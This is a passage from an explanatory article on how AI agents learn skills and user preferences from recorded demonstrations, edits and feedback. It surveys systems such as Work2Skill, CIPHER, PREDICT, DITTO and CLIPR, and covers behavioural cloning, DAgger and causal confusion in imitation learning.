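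The model reads the log and opens the images it chooses, rather than receiving the whole recording at once. If a step is unclear, it can return to any moment of the video, even after it has drafted the skill. When it finishes, software checks the file's format and confirms that the model read the task and reread its final text. The software can't check whether the skill is right, and nobody runs the skill at this stage.

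In one published example, the task was to book a table for ten at a restaurant named Cotogna for the following Friday, using a fictional booking site called TableFind. The task also included finding three other restaurants in the Scranton area in case Cotogna was full, and marking the top two as favourites before confirming the reservation with a note. GPT-5.5 examined 22 images and two samples of a two-and-a-half-minute video, wrote a draft and revised it. It produced a thorough skill that has the agent carry the date and party size through every search, check whether the site has reset them, leave Cotogna out of the alternatives and confirm the reservation only after saving the favourites.

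The skill also contains guesses written as rules. GPT-5.5 replaced Cotogna and the party of ten with inputs, but it left "Scranton-area" throughout the instructions, so somebody using the skill in another city would have to notice and correct it. The task never explained what made a restaurant one of the "top two", and the skill defaults to the site's ranking by rating unless the user specifies something else. That is what most people would mean, though someone organizing a party for ten might care more about which restaurants have a big enough table or are within walking distance. A user can change the rule, but only after reading the file closely enough to notice that there was a choice.

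### Loading the skill and following it

An agent with dozens of skills can't read them all before every task, so Claude loads them in stages. It first reads each skill's name and a description of at most 200 characters. If the description fits the task, it reads the main file, and it opens other documents only when it needs them. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their skill descriptions because long ones bloat the model's context, the text it has to read before it acts.

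This arrangement suits procedures and many preferences, but it is awkward for values, because a value applies across situations and a skill is filed under one kind of task. Anthropic recommends keeping each skill focused on a single workflow. Suppose Claude did work out that the traveller hates to keep people waiting, and wrote this into a skill for booking flights. When the same person asks for a taxi to a dinner with friends, Claude does not open the skill, because the description "books flights" does not match the request. To apply the value there, an agent would need some other store of information about the user, or a skill with a much broader description.

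The agent also has to decide how closely to follow a skill. *Work2Skill* tells the agent to treat the skill as advice, give priority to the user's instruction and adapt to the current screen. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of this latitude on 258 web tasks. An agent that could depart from its skill when the page contradicted it succeeded 81.4% of the time, compared with 77.5% for one that had to follow the skill regardless.

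*Syll* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that instead keeps the images from the recording. Syll splits the recording into actions, adds each action's purpose and what the screen should look like afterwards, and packages this with the images as a skill. When the agent runs the skill, Syll tracks the current step and supplies the previous, current and next steps from the recording. After each action, the agent takes a screenshot and moves on if the screen matches what the recording led it to expect. If a page is still loading, the agent waits. If it has lost its place, it tries to find it again without skipping ahead.

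Zhang and colleagues tried this on opening a particular saved farm in the video game *Stardew Valley*. With the demonstration, the agent reached the farm without a stray action. Without it, the agent kept returning to earlier stages and used up its 15 steps before selecting the right save. They ran each version only once, so the example illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often it works. It does show why generalizing isn't always desirable. The icon beside the saved game helped the agent pick the right one, and a written summary might have left out that incidental detail.

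Syll also prepares purchases, deletions and scheduled messages, but waits for the user's approval before carrying them out. For the monthly trip, the traveller could therefore reject flight C before paying for it. That would stop one bad booking, but unless the traveller explained why, the agent would still have to guess what was wrong with the flight.

### How much recorded skills help

*Work2Skill* describes the largest test of the whole process. The researchers collected 350 successful demonstrations, about eight and a half hours in all. Of these, 64 covered tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark of everyday personal and office jobs, and 286 covered tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of general computer use. Each of four models wrote a skill from every demonstration, then attempted the tasks with and without its own skills.

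The researchers also wrote a variant of each MyPCBench task that uses the same application but has different requirements. The models attempted these variants with the skills they had written for the originals. The table shows how many tasks each model fully completed without a skill and with one.

| Model | 64 demonstrated MyPCBench tasks | 64 tasks with changed requirements | 286 demonstrated OSWorld tasks |
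|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 → 31 | 24 → 30 | 203 → 225 |
| Opus 4.8 | 27 → 32 | 29 → 35 | 223 → 227 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6 → 13 | 8 → 14 | 92 → 103 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 → 8 | 4 → 8 | 77 → 93 |

Every model did better with skills on every set of tasks. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose by 4.67 to 10.54 points out of 100 on the original MyPCBench tasks and by 3.11 to 7.50 points on OSWorld.

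The first and last columns are a generous test because each skill came from a successful performance of the same task the agent then attempted, so it can give the agent steps that have already worked. The middle column is closer to what users want from a recording. In that column, average scores rose by 3.93 to 8.64 points, and three of the models each completed six more tasks. Six more tasks out of 64 would be weak evidence for any one model, but the result is more convincing because all four models improved.

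Some variants changed the task considerably. One original task was to take an unfinished tax return as far as the review page without submitting it, while its variant was to look up refunds and confirmation details on a return already filed. Little of the first procedure applies to the second, so a skill could help mainly by indicating where things are in the tax program. Other variants kept the procedure but reversed a criterion, such as using the two smallest holdings on a trading site instead of the three largest. The results don't separate these cases, so it is hard to tell how much the models had learned about procedures and how much about navigating the software.

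A demonstration is not enough by itself. The researchers gave the agents guidance that two earlier systems, ShowUI-Aloha and Demo2Tutorial, had produced from the same recordings. Opus 4.8 scored 83.30 on the changed tasks without guidance. Guidance from the earlier systems lowered its score, to 82.66 with one and 81.44 with the other, while a skill from Work2Skill raised it to 87.23. In the restaurant task, GPT-5.5 met all eight requirements with Work2Skill's guidance. With guidance from either of the other two, it made the reservation but neglected the alternatives and the favourites.

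### Which parts of the recording the model needed

The researchers also tested how missing evidence affected the skills GPT-5.5 wrote for the 64 original MyPCBench tasks. With all the evidence, it scored 85.27 and completed 31 tasks. They then removed the images matched to actions, the descriptions of controls from the accessibility tree, or the log of keystrokes and clicks. Each removal lowered the score by 5.02 to 10.63 points and the number of completed tasks by 9 to 14.

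The score fell furthest without the images, to about 74.6, which is no better than GPT-5.5 scored without a skill, even though the model still had the video and could have extracted similar images from it. Completed tasks fell furthest without the log, from 31 to 17, but that condition also removed the captions and click markers from the images, so the loss can't be attributed to missing keystrokes alone. A plain list of actions with the names of the controls produced better skills than raw video, though neither came close to the full set. A long video seems to contain most of what the model needs, but in a form the model has trouble using.

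The model that writes the skill also matters. Skills written by GPT-5.5 raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, from 24.27 to 36.66, slightly more than its own skills did. Skills written by the small model raised GPT-5.5's score by only about one point, although GPT-5.5 did complete ten more tasks in full. Jiang and colleagues found something similar with BrowserBC on 30 web tasks. Skills from Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped both a large and a small agent, while those from a weaker model barely helped either. The small agent nearly caught up with the large one, succeeding on 77% of tasks against 80%, whereas in *Work2Skill* the gap between the models stayed wide. Jiang and colleagues' tasks involved only reading, which may explain the difference, since a weak model can be given the correct procedure and still fail to carry out a long series of clicks.

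BrowserBC reports larger gains than Work2Skill. On WebArena-Hard, a set of 258 tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites, skills raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 60.5% to 81.4% and cut its median number of steps from 24 to 16. But each skill came from demonstrations of the same family of tasks, so the result resembles the generous columns of the table more than the middle one. On ClawBench, which uses live websites, successes rose from 50 to 104 out of 152 tasks. There, the model writing the skills could also use the evaluator's rubric. Jiang and colleagues barred answers from the skills, but the rubric still reveals what the evaluator will look for, so the ClawBench result is weak evidence about what the demonstrations contributed.

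### A completed task and a good choice

All of these experiments measure whether the agent completed a task, and in *Work2Skill* the criteria for completing it are in the instruction. In one of the 64 pairs, the original instruction is to book an evening or night flight to New York next Friday with a seat on the left of the plane, and the variant is to book a morning flight to Philadelphia next Tuesday with a seat on the right. An agent can score full marks on both by learning from the recording how the airline's site works and taking the preferences from the request. It doesn't have to work out why the user wants to sit on the left, or whether they would give up that seat for an earlier arrival.

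The agent still had the instruction when the researchers removed parts of the recording, so the losses they measured reflect missing knowledge about software. The demonstrators' clicks are good evidence of how to reserve a table or choose a seat, but the preferences in the tasks were not their own, because the benchmark's designers had written the tasks.

The traveller's request to "book the same trip" is harder, because it leaves out the reasons for the original choice, which the agent most needs to know. To test this, researchers would have to record people making their own choices, leave the reasons out of the later request, and then ask the same people whether the agent had chosen well. Booking flight C would fail such a test, but it could earn full marks under the scoring in *Work2Skill*, since the agent would have reached the right site, entered the right date and paid for a valid ticket.

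## Inferring a user's preferences from what the user does

To pass such a test, an agent would have to work out what the user wants as well as how to do the task. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, distinguish explicit preferences, which users state, from implicit ones, which an agent infers from behaviour or context. In their notation, an ordinary agent follows a policy π(*a* | *s*, *h*), which gives the probability of action *a* in situation *s* when the agent's memory holds *h*. A personalized agent follows π(*a* | *s*, *h*, *p*), where *p* represents one user's preferences, so the same request can lead to different actions for different people. The representation can be numerical, such as a reward function, or a sentence like "prefers direct flights".

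A language model can produce such a sentence by comparing the user's choice or edit with what the agent would have done, and proposing a preference that explains the difference. The agent then checks the proposed preference against past cases, stores it and retrieves it in similar situations. If the agent had booked the traveller's first trip, it might have picked flight A to save £60. The traveller's choice of flight B shows that something mattered more than the price, and the reason must be a feature on which the two flights differ. That still leaves the stop, the arrival time and the airline as possible reasons.

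### Learning from corrections

People often edit a draft from a writing assistant before they use it, and their edits are free evidence about what they wanted. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built an algorithm called CIPHER to learn from this evidence. The user supplies a text, such as an article to summarize. CIPHER finds the most similar texts from earlier rounds, and GPT-4 merges the preferences it inferred from them into one description. With this description in its prompt, GPT-4 writes a draft *y*, which the user edits into *y*′. The cost of the round is

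*c* = Δ(*y*, *y*′),

where Δ is the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version. If the cost is above a small threshold, GPT-4 proposes a preference that would explain the edits, and CIPHER stores it with the text that prompted it. If the user changed little or nothing, CIPHER stores the description it had just used. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and the user can read and correct what CIPHER has written.

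Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user's preferences depended on where each text came from, which CIPHER did not know. For example, the user preferred bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a second-person story for Reddit posts. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, the best versions of CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails.

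Two simpler methods inferred a single preference and applied it to every text. On the summaries, the user had to edit more with these methods than with the agent that learned nothing. A traveller could likewise have more to correct if an agent concluded from one booking that they always want direct flights.

CIPHER's descriptions were often wrong even when they saved work. In the version whose summaries needed the least editing, the description was closer to the true preference than to those of the other four sources 48% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In a small human evaluation by Gao and colleagues, seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's to the best rival method's in 73% of them. Three more people edited CIPHER's summaries, but they followed preferences the researchers had given them, so the study didn't test whether CIPHER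 could infer people's own preferences.

### Checking a preference against other cases

CIPHER stores its first explanation without testing it. PREDICT (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) tests the preferences it has inferred so far by using them to attempt the task and comparing the result with what the user did. If the two differ, a language model revises the preferences and the system tries again, up to three times. PREDICT also splits each preference into parts. For example, "direct morning flights" would become "direct flights" and "arrivals before noon", so the agent could drop one and keep the other.

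PREDICT then checks each part of the preference against the user's earlier examples. A language model scores each example from −2 (strongly contradicts that part) to +2 (strongly confirms it). Once a part has scores from at least two examples, PREDICT discards it if the average is below 0.25. Suppose the agent suspects that the traveller dislikes flight A's airline. Two of the traveller's five earlier bookings were with that airline, so they score −2 each, and the other three score +1, 0 and 0. The average is −0.6, so the agent drops the idea.

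This check is good at removing coincidences, but it can't separate two explanations that have always occurred together. If all five flights were direct and arrived in the morning, both preferences would pass. The check could also remove a real preference that rarely matters. For example, one mild confirmation and four neutral examples average 0.2, which is below the threshold.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PREDICT in a small grid world and on writing tasks adapted from CIPHER's. In both, the user completed the whole task instead of correcting the agent, so the evidence was closer to a demonstration. Users in the grid world collected objects with shapes and colours they liked and avoided those they disliked. They also picked up neutral objects on their way, which the written record did not distinguish from the objects they wanted. With five examples per user, PREDICT's objects earned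 an average of 1.40 points, compared with 2.06 for an agent told the true preferences. An agent trained to directly imitate the user's moves scored about zero, so putting preferences into words helped greatly when examples were scarce.

In the writing tasks, PREDICT scored 41 points higher than CIPHER on a scale where 0 is the score of an agent given none of the user's preferences and 100 is the score of an agent told all of them. But a stripped-down version that works like CIPHER and uses PREDICT's prompts scored about 31 points higher than CIPHER. Most of the improvement came from better prompts, and the repeated attempts, splitting and checking together added about 10 points. GPT-4o played the users in the writing tasks, and fixed rules determined their preferences in the grid world, so PREDICT shares CIPHER's weakness of being tested on simulated users. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues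 say a full human trial is still needed.

### Learning without a description

A simpler agent, whose prompt contained the user's earlier texts but no description of their preferences, did better than PREDICT on summaries and about equally well on emails. It was especially good at formats, such as writing in the style of a screenplay, while PREDICT was better at tone. An agent with both the earlier texts and the descriptions did best. Some preferences are evidently easier to copy than to describe, which is also why people demonstrate tasks.

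Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, used no descriptions. Their method, DITTO, changes the model's weights using fewer than ten demonstrations. That is normally too few to train on, so DITTO creates more data by assuming that the user's text is better than anything the model writes. After brief training on the demonstrations, the model writes its own versions of the same texts, and DITTO pairs each with the user's. It repeats this as the model improves. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare the user's text with the current model's, 20% compare it with an earlier model's, and 10% compare a later model's text with an earlier one's.

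For each pair, let *w* be the preferred text and *l* the other. Training reduces the loss

−log σ( α log [π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)] − α log [π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)] ),

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a text, π₀ is the probability that it gave after the brief initial training, α is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the user's text becomes more probable relative to the model's. Nothing in the formula identifies what made the user's text better.

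DITTO has the best evidence of the three 2024 systems, because 16 real people judged whether it had learned their own preferences. Each participant supplied four emails, two for each of two tasks, either by editing GPT-4's drafts or by writing their own. They then compared emails on two new tasks without knowing which method had produced each one. The table shows how often each method won.

| Method | Comparisons won |
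|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Ordinary training on the same emails | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the emails as examples | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no guidance | 27.3% |

Many of the participants were PhD students who were used to prompting, and DITTO used a much smaller model than GPT-4. The participants seem to have conveyed something in four emails that they could not get across in a prompt. However, these were preferences about style, and users can easily judge whether an email sounds right by reading it. If DITTO mistook a traveller's wish to be on time for a wish to fly direct, the traveller could not discover this by reading its new weights. The assumption that the user's version is always better is also riskier outside writing, since a traveller who chose one flight may have been just as happy with another.

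### Rules that another model can use

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, built CLIPR, a system that stores a user's preferences in writing so that they can be moved to another model. This generally isn't possible when preferences are learned by changing one model's weights. CLIPR learns from conversation, and afterwards from feedback on whether each of its decisions was right. Because it doesn't watch the user, it is relevant here mainly for how it stores preferences and decides when to revise them.

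CLIPR starts with a few example requests that have several acceptable answers, such as "Get me something to drink with my sandwich". It looks for features on which the answers differ, asks the user about them, and writes a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". It then tracks its accuracy over successive batches of decisions, and considers asking another question when a batch's accuracy falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below the mean so far. It adopts revised rules only if they would have done at least as well as the current ones on the decisions made since the last revision.

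Hyk and Saisubramanian tested that safeguard with a simulated user who gave misleading answers. CLIPR proposed 33 revisions in response, and the check blocked all but 8.

On three benchmarks of household requests, CLIPR chose the option that matched the user's preferences more often than CIPHER did. The figures below are averages over four language models.

| Benchmark | No information about the user | CIPHER | CLIPR |
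|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiK (kitchen requests) | 50.3% | 72.8% | 83.3% |
| Housekeep (tidying a house) | 28.0% | 44.4% | 47.8% |
| Mobile Manipulation (fetching objects) | 30.8% | 57.7% | 67.1% |

The comparison favours CLIPR in one respect, because it could ask the user questions and CIPHER could not. Claude Opus 4.6 simulated the users, whose preferences the researchers had made up. Rules written by one model often worked well for another, and sometimes better than the second model's own rules, although this varied between tasks.

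Hyk and Saisubramanian also ran a study with 30 people. After up to five questions about kitchen preferences, CLIPR chose correctly in 84.0% of familiar situations, compared with 61.4% for CIPHER and 69.5% for GATE, which consults the raw conversation instead of writing rules. Other situations introduced new objects or were set outside the kitchen, but depended on the same underlying preference. CLIPR was right in 87.3% of these and GATE in 85.3%. Evidently, a system that has learned a person's preferences can apply them to unfamiliar cases. But CLIPR learned them by asking, so the study is weak evidence about whether a system could have learned them by watching.

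### Preferences inside a recorded workflow

Alloy, which turns web browsing into an editable chart of subtasks, learns by watching but doesn't keep a separate list of preferences. One language-model agent extracts the user's goals, interests and constraints from the recording, another identifies the steps, and a third combines the two into instructions for each subtask. To handle a new request, Alloy replaces specific details with placeholders and fills them in again. It keeps a preference only if that preference ends up in the instructions for some subtask. Li and colleagues cite a preference for direct flights over cheap ones as an example of what agents tend to miss.

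In their user study, demonstrating did slightly better than prompting, but first-attempt successes varied from task to task. Only four participants tried each combination of task and method.

| Task | Demonstrating | Prompting | Building by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting about a trip on social media | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Planning a weekend trip | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Gathering news on visa policy | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

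Demonstrating did better than prompting overall only because of the social media task. It did worse on trip planning, the task closest to our traveller's problem.

On trip planning and news gathering together, demonstrating succeeded on the first attempt in 5 of 8 cases and prompting in 6. Yet participants rated their experience on these two tasks much higher with Alloy than with prompting. They also rated their own success higher, at 6.13 out of 7 against 4.63, and reported less mental effort, at 1.75 against 3.50. Part of the difference may reflect later attempts, since participants could keep trying. But it also suggests that people can feel understood after a demonstration even if the agent has misread what they want.

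The same caution applies to the participant who thought the AI could imitate the "personal value judgment" in a demonstration. Li and colleagues concede that Alloy captures how people act better than why. It had only the result of the participant's judgment to work with, so it could imitate that result without learning how the participant reached it. All 12 participants later adapted their workflows to a similar task within two attempts, but they did so by typing what should change. The study didn't test whether Alloy would have made the same choices as the participants.

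### Acting on values the user has stated

An agent that had learned a user's values would still have to recognize what they imply on a page of products and offers. Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, presented that March. They built copies of six kinds of website, including shopping, flights and hotels, and gave four agents 14 tasks. Some instructions described the user as holding one of six values, such as tradition, frugality or universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Others gave one of six more concrete preferences, such as vegan food or luxury. The rest gave no guidance. The agents finished about 76% of the runs, which left 427 to analyse.

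Agents without guidance took fewer steps than agents with it, and tended to settle for whatever looked cheap or well rated. Every carton of milk they bought was among the cheapest 40% on offer. Agents with guidance used more filters and compared more options. When given a stated preference, they usually went straight to a matching filter, but when given a value, they reasoned about what would satisfy it. For example, one agent given the value of tradition decided to look for family-owned or long-established cafes.

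The agents did not always act on that reasoning. Some said they would look for a traditional cafe, then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Discount and bestseller badges were especially distracting. GPT-4o averaged 5.86 steps on tasks with a stated value and no badges, but 2.60 on tasks with badges. Agents shopping for a frugal user bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less. The agents in this study are now well behind the best available, so the size of these effects may have changed.

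The study shows that agents can act, though unreliably, on values stated in the prompt. Every value was given this way, so the study did not test whether agents can infer values. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest programming by demonstration as a way for agents to learn implicit values, but they did not try it.

These findings raise a difficulty for inference, because a system that learns by comparing the user's choices with its own learns nothing when the two agree. If an agent chooses cheap products by default, a frugal user has no reason to correct it, so the agent never records that the user is frugal. A later model with different defaults could start buying expensive headphones, because the user's history would contain no evidence of a preference for cheap ones.

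### Habits the user never mentions

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well agents infer a user's unstated preferences. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) studied the simple case of habit. A user who says "Order me a cappuccino" may have six coffee-ordering skills installed and nearly always want the same one. Gan and colleagues simulated 50 such users, each making 500 requests across ten subject areas, and told the agent after every request whether it had chosen the right skill.

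In the version where each user had one fixed favourite per area, a language model with no history chose correctly on 23.9% of new requests. With a complete log of its past successes and failures for that user, it reached 53.4%. The best method, which was correct 84.3% of the time, used a small statistical program to estimate which skill the user would want, allowing for the uncertainty in each estimate. It used the language model only when the user named a skill. A program that simply divided successes by attempts reached 82.5%.

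When Gan and colleagues gave the language model the statistical program's estimates and let it make the final choice, it was right only 34.1% of the time, so its difficulty was not just a lack of information. These figures are for Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, but the combination in which the statistical program made the final choice also did best with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Counting works well for habits because the same options keep coming back and the user keeps indicating which was right. But it doesn't explain the habit. If the user's favourite coffee shop closed, the program could identify the shop that had ranked second, but its counts wouldn't show whether the user had gone to the first for its price, its coffee or the walk. Real users also give less regular feedback than simulated ones, and they change their minds, as Gan and colleagues acknowledge.

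Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, studied how people want an assistant to deal with them. Their benchmark, MemPABench, covers 14 kinds of preference, including how long replies should be and whether the agent should ask before acting. A user's preferences can differ between work and personal life. The researchers used Gemini-3.8-Flash to simulate four users, whose personalities and preferences they took from characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office* and then disguised. Over 99 sessions, the users never stated their preferences and revealed them only by reacting to what the agent did. Five of each user's preferences changed during the sessions.

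The researchers compared four kinds of memory. One was a file of notes that the agent read in full. The other three, Mem0, MemOS and a plain search of old messages, retrieved only items that resembled the current message. The table gives averages over four language models. The last two columns cover preferences that differed between work and personal life, and preferences that changed. They count only cases where the agent got both settings right.

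| What the agent had | Right setting | Right at work and at home | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search of old messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| File of notes | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| The true preference | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random choice would have been right 45.2% of the time, so months of interaction added very little. The retrieval systems often failed at the last step, finding the preference when it was needed. In a sample of 334 decisions, they gave the agent a relevant preference only 7 times. In one case, a user objected to a reminder the agent sent unprompted. All three systems stored the objection, but when the agent next had to decide whether to contact the user, they retrieved material about earlier tasks instead.

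Searching by similarity suits CIPHER's writing tasks, where articles that call for the same style resemble each other, but it is a poor way to find a user's values. If the traveller once complained about keeping friends waiting at a restaurant, a search for past flights would probably miss that complaint, which explains the choice of flight B better than anything in the booking.

The agent read the whole file of notes, which avoided this problem but caused another. One user asked the agent, in a personal session, to deal with one task at a time. The agent recorded this as a general rule and applied it at work, where the user wanted related topics organized together. Li and colleagues found that the agent carried a preference from one setting into the other in 27% of the cases where the user's preferences differed between them. A note that the traveller "wants to arrive before noon" would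 cause the same problem if the meeting moved to the evening.

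## Training a policy to copy demonstrated actions

An agent that keeps notes about a user has to find the right note and apply it in the right setting. Developers can avoid the notes by training the model to copy the demonstrator's actions, which is called behavioural cloning. Nobody then has to put a preference into words, but cloning needs far more data than writing a skill does. With five examples per user, the agent that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained to imitate users' moves scored about zero. Developers therefore tend to train on large collections of demonstrations, often from many people, which makes it harder to tell whose preferences the policy has learned.

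### From recordings to a policy

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau drove the NavLab vehicle while a computer recorded camera images and his steering angles. He then trained a small neural network to output a steering angle given a camera image. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, calls this the seminal work in the field and describes the promise of such methods as "programming by demonstration".

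The training data are pairs of a situation *s* and the demonstrator's action *a*. Training adjusts the policy's probabilities π(*a* | *s*) to reduce the loss

*L* = −Σ log π(*a* | *s*),

where the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. If the policy gives a probability of 50% to booking flight B on the traveller's screen, that pair adds 0.69 to the loss. At 90% it adds only 0.11. For actions that are numbers, such as a steering angle, a common choice is the squared difference between the demonstrated action and the policy's, which Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*. After training, the policy runs alone. It receives a situation, acts, receives the situation that results, and acts again.

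Developers of language models call this supervised fine-tuning, and they use the same loss to train models on examples of ethical conduct. The loss has no term for the goal of the actions, which inverse reinforcement learning tries to estimate. A policy can lower its loss on the flight booking by responding to the flight's arrival time, its lack of a stop or its position at the top of the list.

### How small errors add up

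Bagnell describes training a policy to copy a person's steering in a racing game. The policy predicted the person's steering well, even on recordings it had not trained on, but it left the track three or four times a lap, and more data did not fix this. Whenever it steered slightly wrong, the car drifted away from the middle of the road, where the person had nearly always driven. The images were then unlike most of those in the training data, so the policy was more likely to make another error.

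Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and the policy's average error rate is *ε* in the situations the demonstrator meets. The chance that the policy makes any error before leaving those situations is then at most *Tε*. Its first error may take it somewhere the training data never covered, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. If a wrong step costs at most 1, that adds at most *T* to the total. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

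*Tε* × *T* = *T*²*ε*.

With 50 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 50² × 0.01 = 25 wrong steps. If errors did not compound, the expected number would be 50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

A policy can average 25 wrong steps, but only if it goes wrong on the first step half the time, never recovers, and otherwise makes no errors. That pattern is unusual, though its error rate still averages 1% over the 50 steps. If the chance of an error is 1% at every step and the policy never recovers, it gets about 11 steps wrong on average, still more than twenty times 0.5. A booking agent could fail this way by picking the wrong month on an early page. Every demonstrator picked the right month, so no recording shows how to get back from a page with no flights.

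### Letting the teacher correct the policy

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm that lets the policy make its mistakes during training. DAgger first trains a policy to clone the demonstrations, then runs it and records the situations it gets into. The teacher supplies the action they would have taken in each situation, while the policy stays in control. DAgger adds these pairs of situations and actions to the data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats.

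The bound becomes roughly *uTε*, where *ε* is the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If *u* is 2, the bound for 50 steps and a 1% error rate is 1 instead of 25. But some mistakes can't be undone, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket. *u* can then be as large as *T*, which makes the bound no better than before.

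In Bagnell's racing game, DAgger quickly brought the number of falls per lap close to zero with the same number of examples from the teacher. The corrections also give information about the user that ordinary recordings lack. A careful traveller may never put the wrong flight in the basket, so only a correction would show whether they would start again or accept that flight to save time. The drawback is that the user would have to look at screen after screen and say what they would have done, which is a lot to ask of someone who recorded a task to avoid doing it again.

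### When longer tasks are no harder

Ross and Bagnell's bound contains a factor of *T*², but later analysis shows that *T* need not appear at all. One factor of *T* comes from allowing a loss of up to 1 at every step. If the loss is instead 1 for failing the whole task and 0 for succeeding, the bound falls to *Tε*, or 0.5 in the example.

The other *T* comes from counting errors step by step. Consider instead the probability *p* that the policy departs from the demonstrator at any point in a complete task. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly. The bound for SMARTedit's programs then applies to *p*, with whole demonstrations in place of single examples. For 1,000 candidates, about 100 demonstrations are again enough, whether the task has 5 steps or 500. (A longer task may need a richer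 set of candidates, which would bring some of the dependence back.)

According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), theorists have shown that changing the loss function can be enough to remove the harmful dependence on task length when actions are discrete, such as choosing a button. The logarithmic loss above works, and developers of language models already use it. When actions are continuous, such as setting a steering angle, the policy never matches the demonstrator exactly, so it departs from the demonstration at once. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system where small disturbances normally die away.

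With enough demonstrations, compounding error seems manageable for an agent that works by pressing buttons. But the guarantee covers only new tasks that resemble the demonstrated ones. It doesn't cover a traveller whose meeting has moved to the evening, and a policy that matched every recorded booking for the wrong reason could fail there.

### Braking because the light is on

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but on the road only the second drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to brake when the light is on. Since the light comes on only after braking,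 the network has no reason to start.

The light predicts the driver's next action so well because the two share a cause. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), the hazard on the road both makes the driver brake and turns on the light. The light predicts that action throughout the recordings, including any that the developers keep back for testing, so the usual test doesn't reveal the mistake. The test can even favour the worse policy. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared a network given the car's recent path with one that was not. The network given the path predicted the demonstrator better, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

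De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs hidden. With *n* inputs, this gives 2ⁿ versions of the policy, including one that ignores the light. The algorithm then either asks the expert what to do in situations where the versions' actions differ most, or runs the versions and compares their driving scores. Both options need information from outside the recording. No general solution has appeared since. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving policies that stay stopped because a stopped car in the data usually stayed stopped, and robots that respond to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. It finds that each case has needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert during training.

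A policy cloned from a careful accountant could fail in a similar way. Suppose the accountant notices that a supplier's bank details have changed, marks the invoice "on hold", and phones the supplier before paying. In the recordings, nearly every phone call follows an "on hold" mark, so the policy may learn to phone when it sees the mark and pay when it doesn't. It would then match the accountant on nearly every recorded invoice. Working alone, though, it would pay the first fraudulent invoice, because nobody would have marked it "on hold" and the policy hasn't learned to be suspicious of changed bank details.

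Unlike de Haan and colleagues' networks, a language model has probably been trained on text that says changed bank details are a sign of fraud. That makes the right explanation easier to find, but the loss is the same for both explanations as long as they predict the recorded actions equally well.

### Demonstrators who want different things

So far the data have come from one person, or from people who agree. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) studies data from people who disagree. In one example, two experts record their driving, one putting speed first and the other safety. A policy trained on both sets of recordings drives fast in some situations and cautiously in others, which serves neither aim consistently.

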